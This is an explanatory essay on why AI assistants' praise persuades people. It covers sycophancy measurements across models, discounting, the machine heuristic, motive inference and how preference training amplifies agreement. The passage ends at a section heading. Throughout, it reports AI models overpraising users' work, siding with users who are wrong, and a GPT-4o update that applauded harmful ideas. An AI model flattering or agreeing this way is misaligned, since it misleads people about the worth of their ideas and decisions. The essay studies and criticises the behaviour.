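# Why praise from AI assistants persuades: the role of perceived machine objectivity

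## How people weigh praise from a friend and from an AI assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write fluent replies. People use them to write drafts, look things up and judge their own work. Their feedback tends to be favourable, often more than the work deserves. Researchers in computer science, psychology and communication study how common such praise is and how it affects people. One proposed reason for its effect is that people think a computer is objective because it has no friendship to protect and nothing to gain.

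Suppose a researcher describes an idea for an experiment to a friend in her field, who says it is original and well worth pursuing. She then gives a chatbot the same description and gets much the same response. She knows her friend would have found something kind to say about almost any idea she brought him, so his praise barely changes her opinion. The chatbot's praise feels more like a test result than a kindness, and she starts to think the idea might really be good.

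### Sycophancy, flattery, trust and influence

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is deserved. Flattery, a narrower term, is praise given without regard to whether the recipient deserves it. Communication scholars usually include a motive in the definition too. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reviews literature in which a flatterer praises to gratify someone's vanity and get something in return. That motive fits a person seeking favor better than a chatbot, which has no career to advance, so the definition used here leaves it out.

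Deserved praise is harder to define. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that scores how strongly a reply praises the user, estimates how much praise is warranted, and counts only the excess. The estimate of warranted praise rises with the gap between the quality of the contribution and what one would expect of that person. Adding 5 and 5 therefore warrants some praise for a child but none for a mathematics professor. This is a sensible standard for good manners, but praise that meets it, such as "excellent, for a first-year student", can still tell a researcher little about whether an experiment will work.

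Trust also differs from influence. Trust is what people say about a source's competence and integrity when researchers ask them. Influence is how much a message changes the recipient's beliefs, confidence or intentions, which researchers measure by comparing people who received the message with people who received a different one. Someone can say she doesn't trust chatbots and still be more confident in her idea after talking to one.

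Experimenters often report such differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. For example, people who read praise attributed to a chatbot might rate their own idea at 5.3 out of 7 on average, while people who read the same praise attributed to a person rate theirs at 5.0. If the standard deviation in each group is 1.5, d is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the chatbot group score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

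### Why models flatter, and how much

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then train it on example conversations that pair requests with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). After that, the model learns from comparisons in which people mark which of two replies they prefer. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer agreeable replies in these comparisons, so the model learns to produce more of them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update with this problem. Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article for the Russian outlet TechInsider, that the company withdrew the update within days because users complained that the chatbot was delighted by every idea they had, including harmful ones. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate likes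 and dislikes.

Human ratings may not be the main cause of this flattery, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) took three small open models whose developers had published a copy from every training stage, and ran three sycophancy tests on each copy. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the test closest to flattery, which measures how far a model protects the user's self-image, scores were 41% to 53% after the first training stage and 74% to 84% after supervised fine-tuning, then changed by at most four points during preference training. The result may not apply to the leading commercial assistants, which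 are far larger than these models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, but it suggests that developers introduce much of the flattery through their choice of example answers.

The amount of flattery depends on the year, the model and what one counts as flattery. Most widely quoted figures are old. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports a rate of 58% from SycEval, a test that challenged the answers of three assistants of that time. That figure includes cases in which the challenge was correct and the model was right to change its answer. The other well-known figure comes from Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues, who compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with human advisers. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the models were 49% more likely than people to affirm the user's point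 of view. They sided with the writer in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes in which human readers had largely judged the writer to be in the wrong.

The best figures on excessive praise date from June 2026, when Vennemeyer and colleagues found it in 15.1% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates varied widely by subject. Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of replies on chemistry questions and in 41.9% of replies on moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek's model 67.7%. The models rarely overpraise when a question has an answer key. A proposal for an experiment has none, so the rate of excessive praise for proposals is probably closer to the rate for moral reasoning than to the rate for chemistry.

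All such figures may be unreliable because they usually depend on another language model's judgments, and according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), researchers seldom check those judgments against human perception. Vennemeyer and colleagues did check, using pairs of replies in which people had marked only one as excessive. Their measure ranked the pairs correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 acting as judge. Even two experienced schoolteachers who labelled the same replies reached only moderate agreement.

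Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers roughly 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader checked them for sycophancy, based partly on whether Claude kept its praise in proportion to the merit of the user's ideas. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user did not. In a harder test, in which the model had to continue conversations that earlier versions had handled sycophantically, Claude Opus 4.7's rate on relationships was half that of Opus 4.6.

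The evidence on sycophancy as of late 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more replies that are too discouraging. Gubailovsky, writing on 24 November 2026, describes a Stanford retest of 50 well-known model behaviours on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had almost disappeared in the newer models, but three had grown stronger, including agreeing with the user. Both reports can be right, since one company's models can improve while the field as a whole gets worse. Neither gives a rate for unearned praise in the newest flagship models.

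A model can also overpraise through poor judgment rather than flattery. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which described the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after expert teams used it on biology tasks. The model had overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. This error misleads a researcher who wants to know whether her idea is original as much as flattery would.

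### Discounting

The researcher's response to her friend is called discounting in attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. Harold Kelley formulated the discounting principle in the early 1970s: people give less weight to one possible cause of an event when another plausible cause is also present. The friend's praise has at least two possible causes, the merit of the idea and his affection for her. Affection alone would have been enough to produce the praise, so she learns little from it about the idea's merit. He may believe every word, but his praise is still weak evidence if he would have believed the same about a worse idea.

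Edward Jones examined self-interested praise in his 1964 book *Ingratiation*. The more a person depends on someone, the more reason he has to please them, and the more reason they have to suspect him. A student gains most from admiring a professor's lecture just before the professor marks the exams, but that is also when the professor is least likely to believe him. Praise counts for more when it comes from someone who had a reason to withhold it, such as a rival or a referee known for being harsh.

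People therefore discount praise only when something suggests a cause other than merit, and when the praise comes from a person, that clue usually lies in the relationship. Du and colleagues observe that human sycophancy nearly always takes place within roles that both parties understand, such as employee and supervisor or salesperson and customer, and that these roles help people interpret it. A chatbot has no such settled role and may shift from assistant to expert or confidant. The exchange is also private, so no colleague is there to show doubt. The usual cues for discounting praise are missing, even though the chatbot may be just as prone as a person to praise weak work.

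### What praise is worth as evidence

Probability theory puts a number on this. The strength of praise as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the source praises good work than bad work:

likelihood ratio = (share of good ideas the source praises) ÷ (share of bad ideas the source praises)

A person can update a belief by converting its probability to odds, multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converting the result back to a probability. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

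The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose one in five of the researcher's ideas is good, so before she asks anyone, her belief that this one is good is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Her friend praises 95% of good ideas and 80% of bad ones. Good ideas are therefore about 1.19 times as likely as bad ones to get his praise (0.95 ÷ 0.80), and his praise raises her belief to 23%. Now suppose she assumes the chatbot is a neutral assessor that praises 80% of good ideas and only 20% of bad ones. That ratio is 4, so its praise raises the odds to 1 to 1 and her belief to 50%. But if the chatbot actually praises 95% of good ideas and 85% of bad ones, it is slightly less discriminating than her friend, and its praise justifies a belief of only 22%.

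| Source | Praises good ideas | Praises bad ideas | Likelihood ratio | Belief after praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| Chatbot, as she imagines it | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Chatbot, as it behaves | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 22% |

Out of 100 ideas, 20 are good and 80 are bad. The chatbot praises 19 of the good ones and 68 of the bad ones, so 19 of the 87 ideas it praises are good. The assessor she imagines would have praised 16 good ideas and 16 bad ones.

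She puts the chance that her idea is good at 50% when it should be 22%. She reasoned correctly, but from a false belief about how often the chatbot praises bad ideas. The size of her error depends heavily on the assumed rates, and 85% praise for bad ideas is a harsh assumption for a good current model. If the chatbot praised 90% of good ideas and 45% of bad ones, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and the correct estimate would be 33%. Published sycophancy rates can't settle which case is closer to the truth, because the ratio requires the rates of praise for both good and bad ideas, and those studies mostly report how often replies are sycophantic.

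Neutrality alone does not make praise informative. Deciding which ideas to praise by flipping a coin would be neutral, but good and bad ideas would be praised equally often, giving a ratio of 1. To reach a ratio of 4, the chatbot must be able to tell good ideas from bad ones and have no bias towards pleasing her. By the same arithmetic, criticism from a habitual flatterer is informative. The chatbot in the example withholds praise from 5% of good ideas and 15% of bad ones, so a reply without praise should lower her belief that her idea is good from 20% to about 8%.

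### Three explanations

People may trust a chatbot's praise because of its perceived objectivity, meaning how neutral and fair they think it is, whether or not it really is. On this view, they use a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic, assuming that a judgment is accurate and unbiased because a machine made it. They also see no motive for the machine to be kind, so they don't discount its praise as they would a friend's. Cody Turner, an ethicist at Bentley University, told Scientific American that users subconsciously see a computer as more objective than a human, and Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research in which users generally did not regard an AI's praise as strategic. If this explanation is right, the same praise should persuade readers less when they believe a person wrote it.

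On a rival view, people enjoy praise and warm to whoever gives it, whether a person or a machine. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer even when they knew the feedback was insincere. If this view is right, the researcher is wrong to think that her friend's compliment didn't move her. It did, and she just has a better explanation for why it shouldn't have.

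The remaining possibility is that the praise persuades because of its content. A friend might just say "great idea", while a chatbot writes three paragraphs that name the design's strengths and compare it with the usual approach, much as a referee would. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told one test user, whose moral reasoning was shallow, that they had given a "nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". A remark like that reads as a comparison with other people's answers, which an assessor would be in a position to make. If the content explains the effect, the same three paragraphs should persuade about as well under the friend's name, and a bare "great idea" from the chatbot should persuade very little.

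## The view that people treat machine judgments as neutral

The objectivity explanation starts from everyday experience with machines. A calculator gives the same total whoever presses the keys, and a bathroom scale shows the same number whether the person on it is vain or modest. On this view, years of using such devices lead people to expect that a machine applies one procedure to everybody. They carry that expectation over to chatbots, so a chatbot's praise for an idea seems to be about the idea alone.

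*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who often turned to chatbots for emotional support. Some of them called the AI objective and unbiased because it isn't human.

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, introduced the term "machine heuristic" in *The MAIN Model* (2008). He stated it as the rule that if a machine chose a news story, the choice must be objective and free of ideological bias. He offered the rule as a probable explanation for the results of an experiment that he and Clifford Nass had published in 2001. They showed people identical online news stories but attributed the selection to news editors, a computer, other readers or the participants themselves. People rated the stories higher in quality when they thought a computer, rather than editors, had chosen them.

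That result is limited evidence for a general theory of how people respond to machines. Waddell (2025) notes in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* that the computer had no similar advantage over the editors on credibility, liking or representativeness. Participants' favourite source was other readers, and Sundar explained this by a separate rule, that people assume a story is good if many others like it. The computer was also selecting news stories, whereas a chatbot that praises a user's idea is judging the user's own work.

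### How the shortcut is supposed to work

MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four features of digital technology that Sundar thinks affect how credible people find what they read. The machine heuristic belongs to agency, which concerns who or what seems to be the source. Something on the screen, such as a program's name, signals that a message comes from a machine. This signal, which Sundar calls a cue, brings to mind a stored rule that machines are unbiased. The person applies the rule and finds the message credible without having to ask whether its arguments are good.

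Sundar built this account on persuasion research, which distinguishes careful analysis of a message from quick reliance on rules of thumb. Another such rule is that a long message is a strong one, and a chatbot's three paragraphs of praise could trigger that rule just as easily. People can also use a shortcut while thinking carefully. The researcher might read the chatbot's reasons closely but assume they are impartial. Sundar adds that people are usually unaware of using a shortcut and just feel that the message is credible. Interviews therefore can't show for certain whether people are using the rule, since someone who never mentions objectivity may still be relying on it.

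On this account, people rely on the rule that machines are unbiased only if they notice that they are dealing with a machine, the rule comes to mind easily, and it suits the task. The first condition is usually met with AI assistants, because users know they are typing to a machine. The other two are less certain, since people differ in how firmly they believe that machines are unbiased, and few would apply the rule to every kind of judgment.

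### The airline-booking experiment

Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested whether the strength of the belief matters. They recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to find and buy a plane ticket with the help of a machine or human chat agent. After returning the flight details, the agent asked for a credit card number. Participants then reported whether they intended to provide it, according to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*. They also responded to five statements about interacting with machines, which showed how firmly they held the belief.

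People were more willing to give their card number to the machine than to the human agent. The difference came from those who already believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans; the type of agent made no difference to the others. Strong believers were no more willing than weak believers to give the number to the human agent, so they weren't simply more willing to share their details with anyone. This fits the theory, which predicts that the cue affects only people who hold the rule.

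The experiment provides only limited evidence about praise. Participants stated an intention, which is easier than handing over a real card number, and 160 people is a small sample for comparing strong and weak believers within each of two groups. The belief was also about whether machines can be trusted with personal data, which is different from whether they can judge if an experiment is worth running. Penn State suggests that people trust machines with data because machines don't gossip or intend to use it illegally.

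### What the scale measures

In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) used three surveys to develop a questionnaire that measures the belief. First, 270 people answered open-ended questions. The researchers used these answers and their own definition to write survey items, which they gave to 448 people. They analyzed the responses with exploratory factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together. A final survey of 411 people confirmed the pattern. The finished scale uses seven items to measure how strongly someone holds the belief. The surveys also produced six groups of words that describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

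Someone who holds the belief strongly should tend to agree with all seven items. The six groups of words each contribute to the belief, but they need not occur together in one person. Fairness is only one of the six, and someone may think machines are expert and efficient without thinking they are fair. A high score therefore shows that someone expects machines to perform better than people, but she may expect this because she thinks they are fast and knowledgeable, without having any view on their neutrality.

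The definition of the machine heuristic has shifted over the years. In 2008 the rule was that machines are objective, in 2019 that they are secure and trustworthy, and by 2024 that they perform better than people. These beliefs have different consequences for praise, which is good evidence only when its source is both competent and unbiased. Someone who thinks a chatbot is expert but biased toward flattery should discount its praise, and someone who thinks it is neutral but ignorant should ignore it. Sundar's 2008 list of traits that people attribute to a machine-like interface includes randomness as well as objectivity, and random praise would be worthless. A researcher who trusts a chatbot because she thinks it has read every paper in her field is relying on the machine heuristic in its broad sense, but perceived objectivity doesn't explain her trust.

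### Machines as poor judges of nuance

Many people believe that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgments. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, call this the negative machine heuristic and distinguish it from a positive one, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans. They showed 676 Americans a social media post and told them that an AI, a person or both had decided whether to flag it as hate speech or a sign of suicidal thoughts. People who distrusted other humans tended to trust the AI more. Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* reports that "power users", people with a lot of experience of information technology, tended to trust the AI less and doubted that machines could detect the nuances of human language.

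It is hard to say which group the researcher belongs to. She discounts one friend's praise for a specific reason, which is different from distrusting people in general. If she uses chatbots every day, she is probably a power user, although the power users' complaint about language is much weaker than it was in 2022.

People can also see machines as less fair than humans. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) compared reactions to identical risk assessments attributed to either a person or an algorithm, and found that people considered the algorithm's less fair and trustworthy. This challenges the objectivity explanation because it concerns fairness directly, and because assessing a person is closer to what a chatbot does with a research idea than selecting news is.

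People's expectations of machine judges also don't suggest that a machine's approval would mean much to them. English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, asked 2,664 people across six experiments about legal cases with little evidence, mostly to predict how a human judge and a computer judge would decide. In one experiment, people rated the computer's likelihood of convicting a bus company at 5.30 on a seven-point scale and the human judge's at 4.61. They also thought the computer was more likely to reward a company for a good deed, though by a smaller margin. People therefore expected the machine to act on evidence that a human would find too thin. If they expect the same of a chatbot, they should be less impressed when it calls something "promising" after a two-paragraph description than when a careful colleague does.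 But people also expected computers to be relatively punitive, which should make a computer's praise count for more.

Whether people prefer human or machine advice also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective (based on opinion or intuition) than for tasks that seem objective (based on measurable facts). In one experiment, Facebook ads offered advice from either a human or an algorithm. According to *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019), a summary for marketers, 2.1% of people clicked on the human adviser's ad for dating advice and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%.

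The way a task is described can make it seem more objective. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports on an ad for algorithmic dating advice, which claimed that studies show quantifiable data is the best basis for choosing whom to date. More people clicked on this ad than on a plain version.

### Whether an idea's promise is a matter of fact

"This is a promising research idea" is mostly a subjective judgment. Parts of it can be checked, such as whether someone has already run the experiment and whether the sample is large enough to detect the effect. But two experts can agree on all of that and still disagree about the idea, because they care about different questions or expect different results. The judgment also concerns a single, unusual case. English and colleagues cite research in which people expected machines to miss what is distinctive about a case.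 Patients, for example, doubted that a computer would recognise what was unique about their condition. If these findings apply to her, the researcher will probably prefer her friend's opinion.

She might not, if the chatbot makes the question look like a measurement, for instance by scoring the idea's novelty out of ten. People's preferences may also have changed since 2019. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, set 572 people a task with no correct answer. Those making the decision chose how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and charity if they won. Some first discussed it in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. They rated the chatbot more rational (d = 0.98) and more trustworthy (d = 0.92) than the human advisers, both large effects. The old preference for human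 advice on subjective matters doesn't hold everywhere.

Perceived neutrality is a doubtful explanation for these ratings, though. Participants also found the chatbot's advice more sycophantic, meaning closer to their initial opinion and more reassuring about it (d = 0.63). The human advisers were other participants with no special expertise, who wrote about 65 words per conversation. The chatbot wrote 525 and was much more likely to give reasons for its recommendations. Despite the higher trust, people's decisions did not differ to a statistically significant degree. They chose to donate an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

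### Belief and trust in studies of news

Some studies of news measure both trust and the belief that machines are neutral. In *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, Wischnewski and Krämer (2022) gave 477 people a short article for or against gender-neutral language in Germany and attributed it to either a journalist or a news algorithm. A person had in fact written both versions. Participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable the article was, and then how far they agreed that a machine's work is objective, error-free, unbiased and accurate.

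Overall, people trusted the article about equally whether it was labeled as written by an algorithm or by a journalist. But people who thought more highly of machines trusted it more, especially under the algorithm label. According to the paper's published coefficients, each extra point on the seven-point belief scale was associated with about 0.32 points more trust when the supposed author was an algorithm and 0.10 points more when it was a journalist.

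Wischnewski and Krämer conclude that participants generally trusted the human author more once the analysis took their beliefs into account. This seems to be a misreading of the model. The figure behind the conclusion, 0.95 points, is the estimated gap for someone whose belief score is zero, on a scale that starts at 1. For everyone else the estimate is:

gap in favour of the human author = 0.95 − 0.22 × belief score

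Someone who completely rejects the heuristic, scoring 1, would trust the human author 0.73 points more than the algorithm. At the average score of 3.79, the human's lead shrinks to about 0.1, and trust in the two is equal at a score of about 4.3. Someone with the top score of 7 would trust the algorithm more by 0.59. The average score was slightly below the midpoint, so the typical participant did not think of machines as particularly objective or accurate.

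Whether readers agreed with the article made a bigger difference, about one point. The AI label lowered trust in articles that readers agreed with, but made no significant difference to trust in articles they disagreed with. Most people want to agree with praise, so if this result carries over from news, the AI label should make praise slightly less convincing, whereas the objectivity explanation predicts that the label would make it more convincing.

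In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible, more objective and less biased. Ratings of the human and AI sources did not differ significantly in the full sample. They differed only among strong endorsers, in an analysis the researchers added later. The researchers call this pattern the "evanishing effect", in which people recognise what kind of source they are reading but it no longer systematically changes their ratings.

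Endorsing the heuristic predicted favourable ratings across a sample that included readers of the human journalist. This is odd, because believing that machines are unbiased gives no reason to think a journalist is. The questionnaire may partly measure a general readiness to trust sources, or a habit of ticking high numbers.

The label had little effect in a larger sample too. Waddell tested 820 people and found no significant difference between supposed human and AI authors on nine of eleven outcomes. On the other two, authenticity and trustworthiness, people preferred the human. Some participants had received instructions that drew their attention to the author, in case readers overlook the byline. Waddell also observes that most studies in this field assume, without testing, that the heuristic causes any difference they find.

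A correlation between belief and trust doesn't show that the belief causes the trust. Wischnewski and Krämer measured the belief after people had read the article, so a convincing article under an AI label could have improved readers' opinion of machines. Enthusiasm for technology could also raise both scores without either affecting the other. The questionnaires also overlap, because someone who agrees that machines work accurately and rates a machine's article as accurate has given almost the same answer twice. The same doubts apply to *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found that trust in a fact-checking service among 291 US adults increased with how strongly its interface triggered the positive machine heuristic.

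To find out whether believing that machines are neutral makes their praise more persuasive, researchers would have to change that belief. They could tell a random half of participants that machine judgments are often biased, have the same chatbot praise everyone's ideas, and compare how much each group's opinion of its own ideas rose. Wischnewski and Krämer call for experiments that manipulate the belief. Such a test would also measure how much the praise influences people, which can't be learned from ratings of an article's credibility.

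### From booking systems to chatty assistants

People presumably learned the rule that machines are neutral from machines it described fairly well, such as calculators and booking systems. These follow fixed steps, give the same answer to the same input, and handle questions where a mistake is easy to spot. A chatbot's answer, however, can change with the wording of the request, and developers train it partly on which replies people like. The rule describes chatbots badly, but people can keep applying a rule after the conditions that made it useful have changed. The objectivity explanation requires only that they do so.

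Long before the current assistants existed, Sundar expected a human-looking interface to weaken the machine heuristic, so that people would presume less objectivity. He also described a competing shortcut, social presence, which is the sense of dealing with a social being. This sense grows stronger when a program uses a voice, natural language or a personality, and Sundar thought it would make emotional content in particular more credible. His example was Ramona, an early online chatbot that was very good at getting strangers to trust it and talk about themselves. If he is right, an assistant that opens with "What a fascinating idea!" undermines the belief in its objectivity that is supposed to make its praise convincing.

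A human manner may also increase trust. In another experiment in *Let the Machine Decide*, people could rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Some read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. The second group relied on the algorithm much less (0.22 compared with 0.41 on the study's measure). But when people also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, the second group's score was 0.36 and the difference largely disappeared. People might therefore see a chatty assistant as less objective than a booking system and still trust it more on whether an idea is promising, because it seems human enough to have good judgment.

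*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that trust in chatbots differs fundamentally from trust in factory automation. People assume that a chatbot is right because it appears knowledgeable, attribute human intentions to it, and infer from its fluency that it is good at other things. None of these habits requires a belief in neutrality. Volpato and colleagues found that the chatbots' personalised, positive language seemed to discourage people from remembering that they were dealing with a machine. Yet some users in the same small study called the AI unbiased because it isn't human, so the two impressions can evidently coexist. If praise persuades because people believe the assistant is neutral, the same praise should be more convincing when delivered flatly than when delivered warmly.

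## The view that a machine's praise is believed because it has no motive

People can think a chatbot has no motive without thinking it is neutral or accurate. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos light has no motive, but its readings are still too low. An examiner, in contrast, may want her students to do well and still mark them fairly. Motive inference is a listener's guess at why a speaker said something. It makes the researcher doubt her friend, even if she thinks he is a good judge of experiments.

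In the lottery study by Maier and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, participants rated the chatbot as both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than a human adviser. This fits the no-motive view better than the view that people trust machines for seeming neutral. Leaning towards participants' own opinions should have made the chatbot seem less neutral, but it need not have made it seem to have a motive. However, the chatbot also gave more reasons than the human advisers did, which could explain the trust equally well.

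In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about asking chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Many respondents called chatbots unbiased, neutral or objective, often in contrast to people they knew. One lived in a rural, religious area and expected better information from a chatbot than from her neighbours. But one person who valued the chatbot as an objective outsider in personal conflicts also found it "too pro-me", and another who called it logical also called it "pandering". Perhaps they minded bias in their own favour less than a neighbour's prejudice.

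### Why people discount a friend's praise and not a chatbot's

The argument applies the discounting principle in three steps:

1. A friend has reasons to praise even a weak idea, because he wants to be kind, keep the friendship and avoid an awkward conversation. The researcher therefore discounts his praise.
2. A chatbot has no affection for the researcher and nothing to gain from pleasing her.
3. Merit is therefore the only explanation left for the chatbot's praise, so she believes it.

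There is some evidence that people accept the second step. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Li in which people thought that bad intentions and self-interest influenced algorithms' decisions less than humans'. The timing of a chatbot's praise also arouses little suspicion. Du and colleagues point out that a skilled flatterer takes the initiative, for example by steering the conversation towards something he can admire. A chatbot mostly waits until the user has presented an idea or opinion before approving of it, so its praise looks less calculated than an unprompted compliment from a colleague who is about to ask for a favour.

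Some users do look for a motive, but they look for it in the company that runs the chatbot rather than in the chatbot itself. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) describes a test in which seven people tried a shopping-advice chatbot. One thought its answers were fair and saw no "agenda or narrative". Two others worried that a real shop's version might steer them towards more expensive products, and one of them was pleased that the test chatbot hadn't praised their choice. The sample is too small to show how common such suspicion is, and a shop's interest in selling is easier to see than an AI company's interest in keeping a researcher happy.

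### How a model can favour the user without a motive

The last step is false. Discounting praise depends on whether something other than merit could have caused it, and a motive is only one such cause. Incompetence is another, since a chatbot that can't tell a good experiment from a bad one may praise both. Training is a third, because it can make favourable replies more likely whether or not the model has a motive to please.

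Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of preference training. Developers first fit a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and gives each a score. They then adjust the assistant so that it produces high-scoring replies more often, without letting it drift too far from its earlier behaviour. In the simplest case, where all replies that agree with a mistaken user get one score and all replies that correct her get another, the effect is:

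new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

Here e is about 2.718, β is how strongly the training favours high scores, and the score gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting. No term in the calculation represents a wish to please the user. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time before this training, which is odds of 2 to 3, and β times the gap is 1. The odds rise to about 1.8 to 1, or 64% agreement. If correcting the user scored higher by the same amount, agreement would fall to about 20%.

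Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement above correction when a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with the models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions as the number of candidates grew, and less common on the others. These partly offsetting effects may help explain why Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that preference training changed sycophancy so little on average.

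Some of the slant is already present before anyone collects preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. Even the versions that had only learned to predict text moved towards a wrong answer when the prompt included someone's claim that it was right, and they moved more when that person was a professor than when the person was unreliable. These early versions mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, whereas every version with later training gave way more often. Both papers measured agreement about facts rather than praise, but they show how a model can favour the user's view without any intent behind it.

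People's motives can still influence a chatbot's reply indirectly. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour a reply because it feels supportive or saves the user's face, even when they don't share the user's belief. If so, the kindness that leads the researcher to discount her friend's praise may also have shaped the chatbot's reply, through strangers who rated other conversations.

A researcher who considers only whether the chatbot has a motive will overlook the interests of the company that makes it. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it tests promising new models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they use the product. The GPT-4o update that it withdrew that April had also used the thumbs ratings as an extra reward in training. According to the company's account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening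 Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users prefer and trust sycophantic models more, and warns that this may give companies an incentive to build them. Companies also have reasons to limit flattery, as the complaints about GPT-4o showed.

### Flattery and praise from shop robots

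In the most direct test of motive inference, Chai, Li and Huang (2026) ran five studies, reported in *Machine talk*, comparing how shoppers respond to positive evaluations from service robots and from human staff. People were more receptive to flattery from a robot but preferred praise from a human. The researchers attribute both results to motive inference, because people saw human flattery as selfish and human praise as meant for the customer's benefit, but saw no motive behind the robot's words.

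Flattery and praise are both positive evaluations here, but people distinguish them by the motive they see in the human offering them. A shop assistant who gushes over a coat seems to want a sale, unlike one who seems to be helping the customer by saying sincerely that it suits them. The definition of flattery used so far leaves out motive, so a chatbot's unearned praise counts as flattery even if the user would consider the same words sincere coming from a person.

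The flattery result supports the motive explanation, because people accepted a compliment more readily when they saw no selfish reason for it. The praise result is harder to apply to the researcher, whose friend isn't selling anything. Customers welcomed human praise because it seemed kind, but she gives her friend's praise less weight because she thinks he is being kind. Kindness makes a compliment more pleasant but weaker evidence. A preference for human praise therefore doesn't show that people believe it more, and receptiveness to a robot's flattery doesn't show that they believe the flattery.

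A shopper complimented on a coat can enjoy the praise without deciding whether it is true, but the researcher has to decide because she may spend months on the experiment. The praise itself may also differ. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that most of the excessive praise in their chatbot data exaggerated the quality of the user's work rather than praising the user as a person. The researcher also has more reason than the shopper to ask whether the source is competent.

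Chai and colleagues also tried to make the robots seem more human. A humanlike appearance didn't change the motives people saw in a robot, but drawing attention to its thought processes did, and it strengthened people's preference for praise over flattery. This may matter for chatbots, because many now show users a summary of their reasoning before answering. If the shop result carries over, users who read these summaries will see more motive in the chatbot and be less tolerant of its flattery. The summaries could also make the praise look better reasoned, so their overall effect on belief is uncertain.

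### Less blame and less credit

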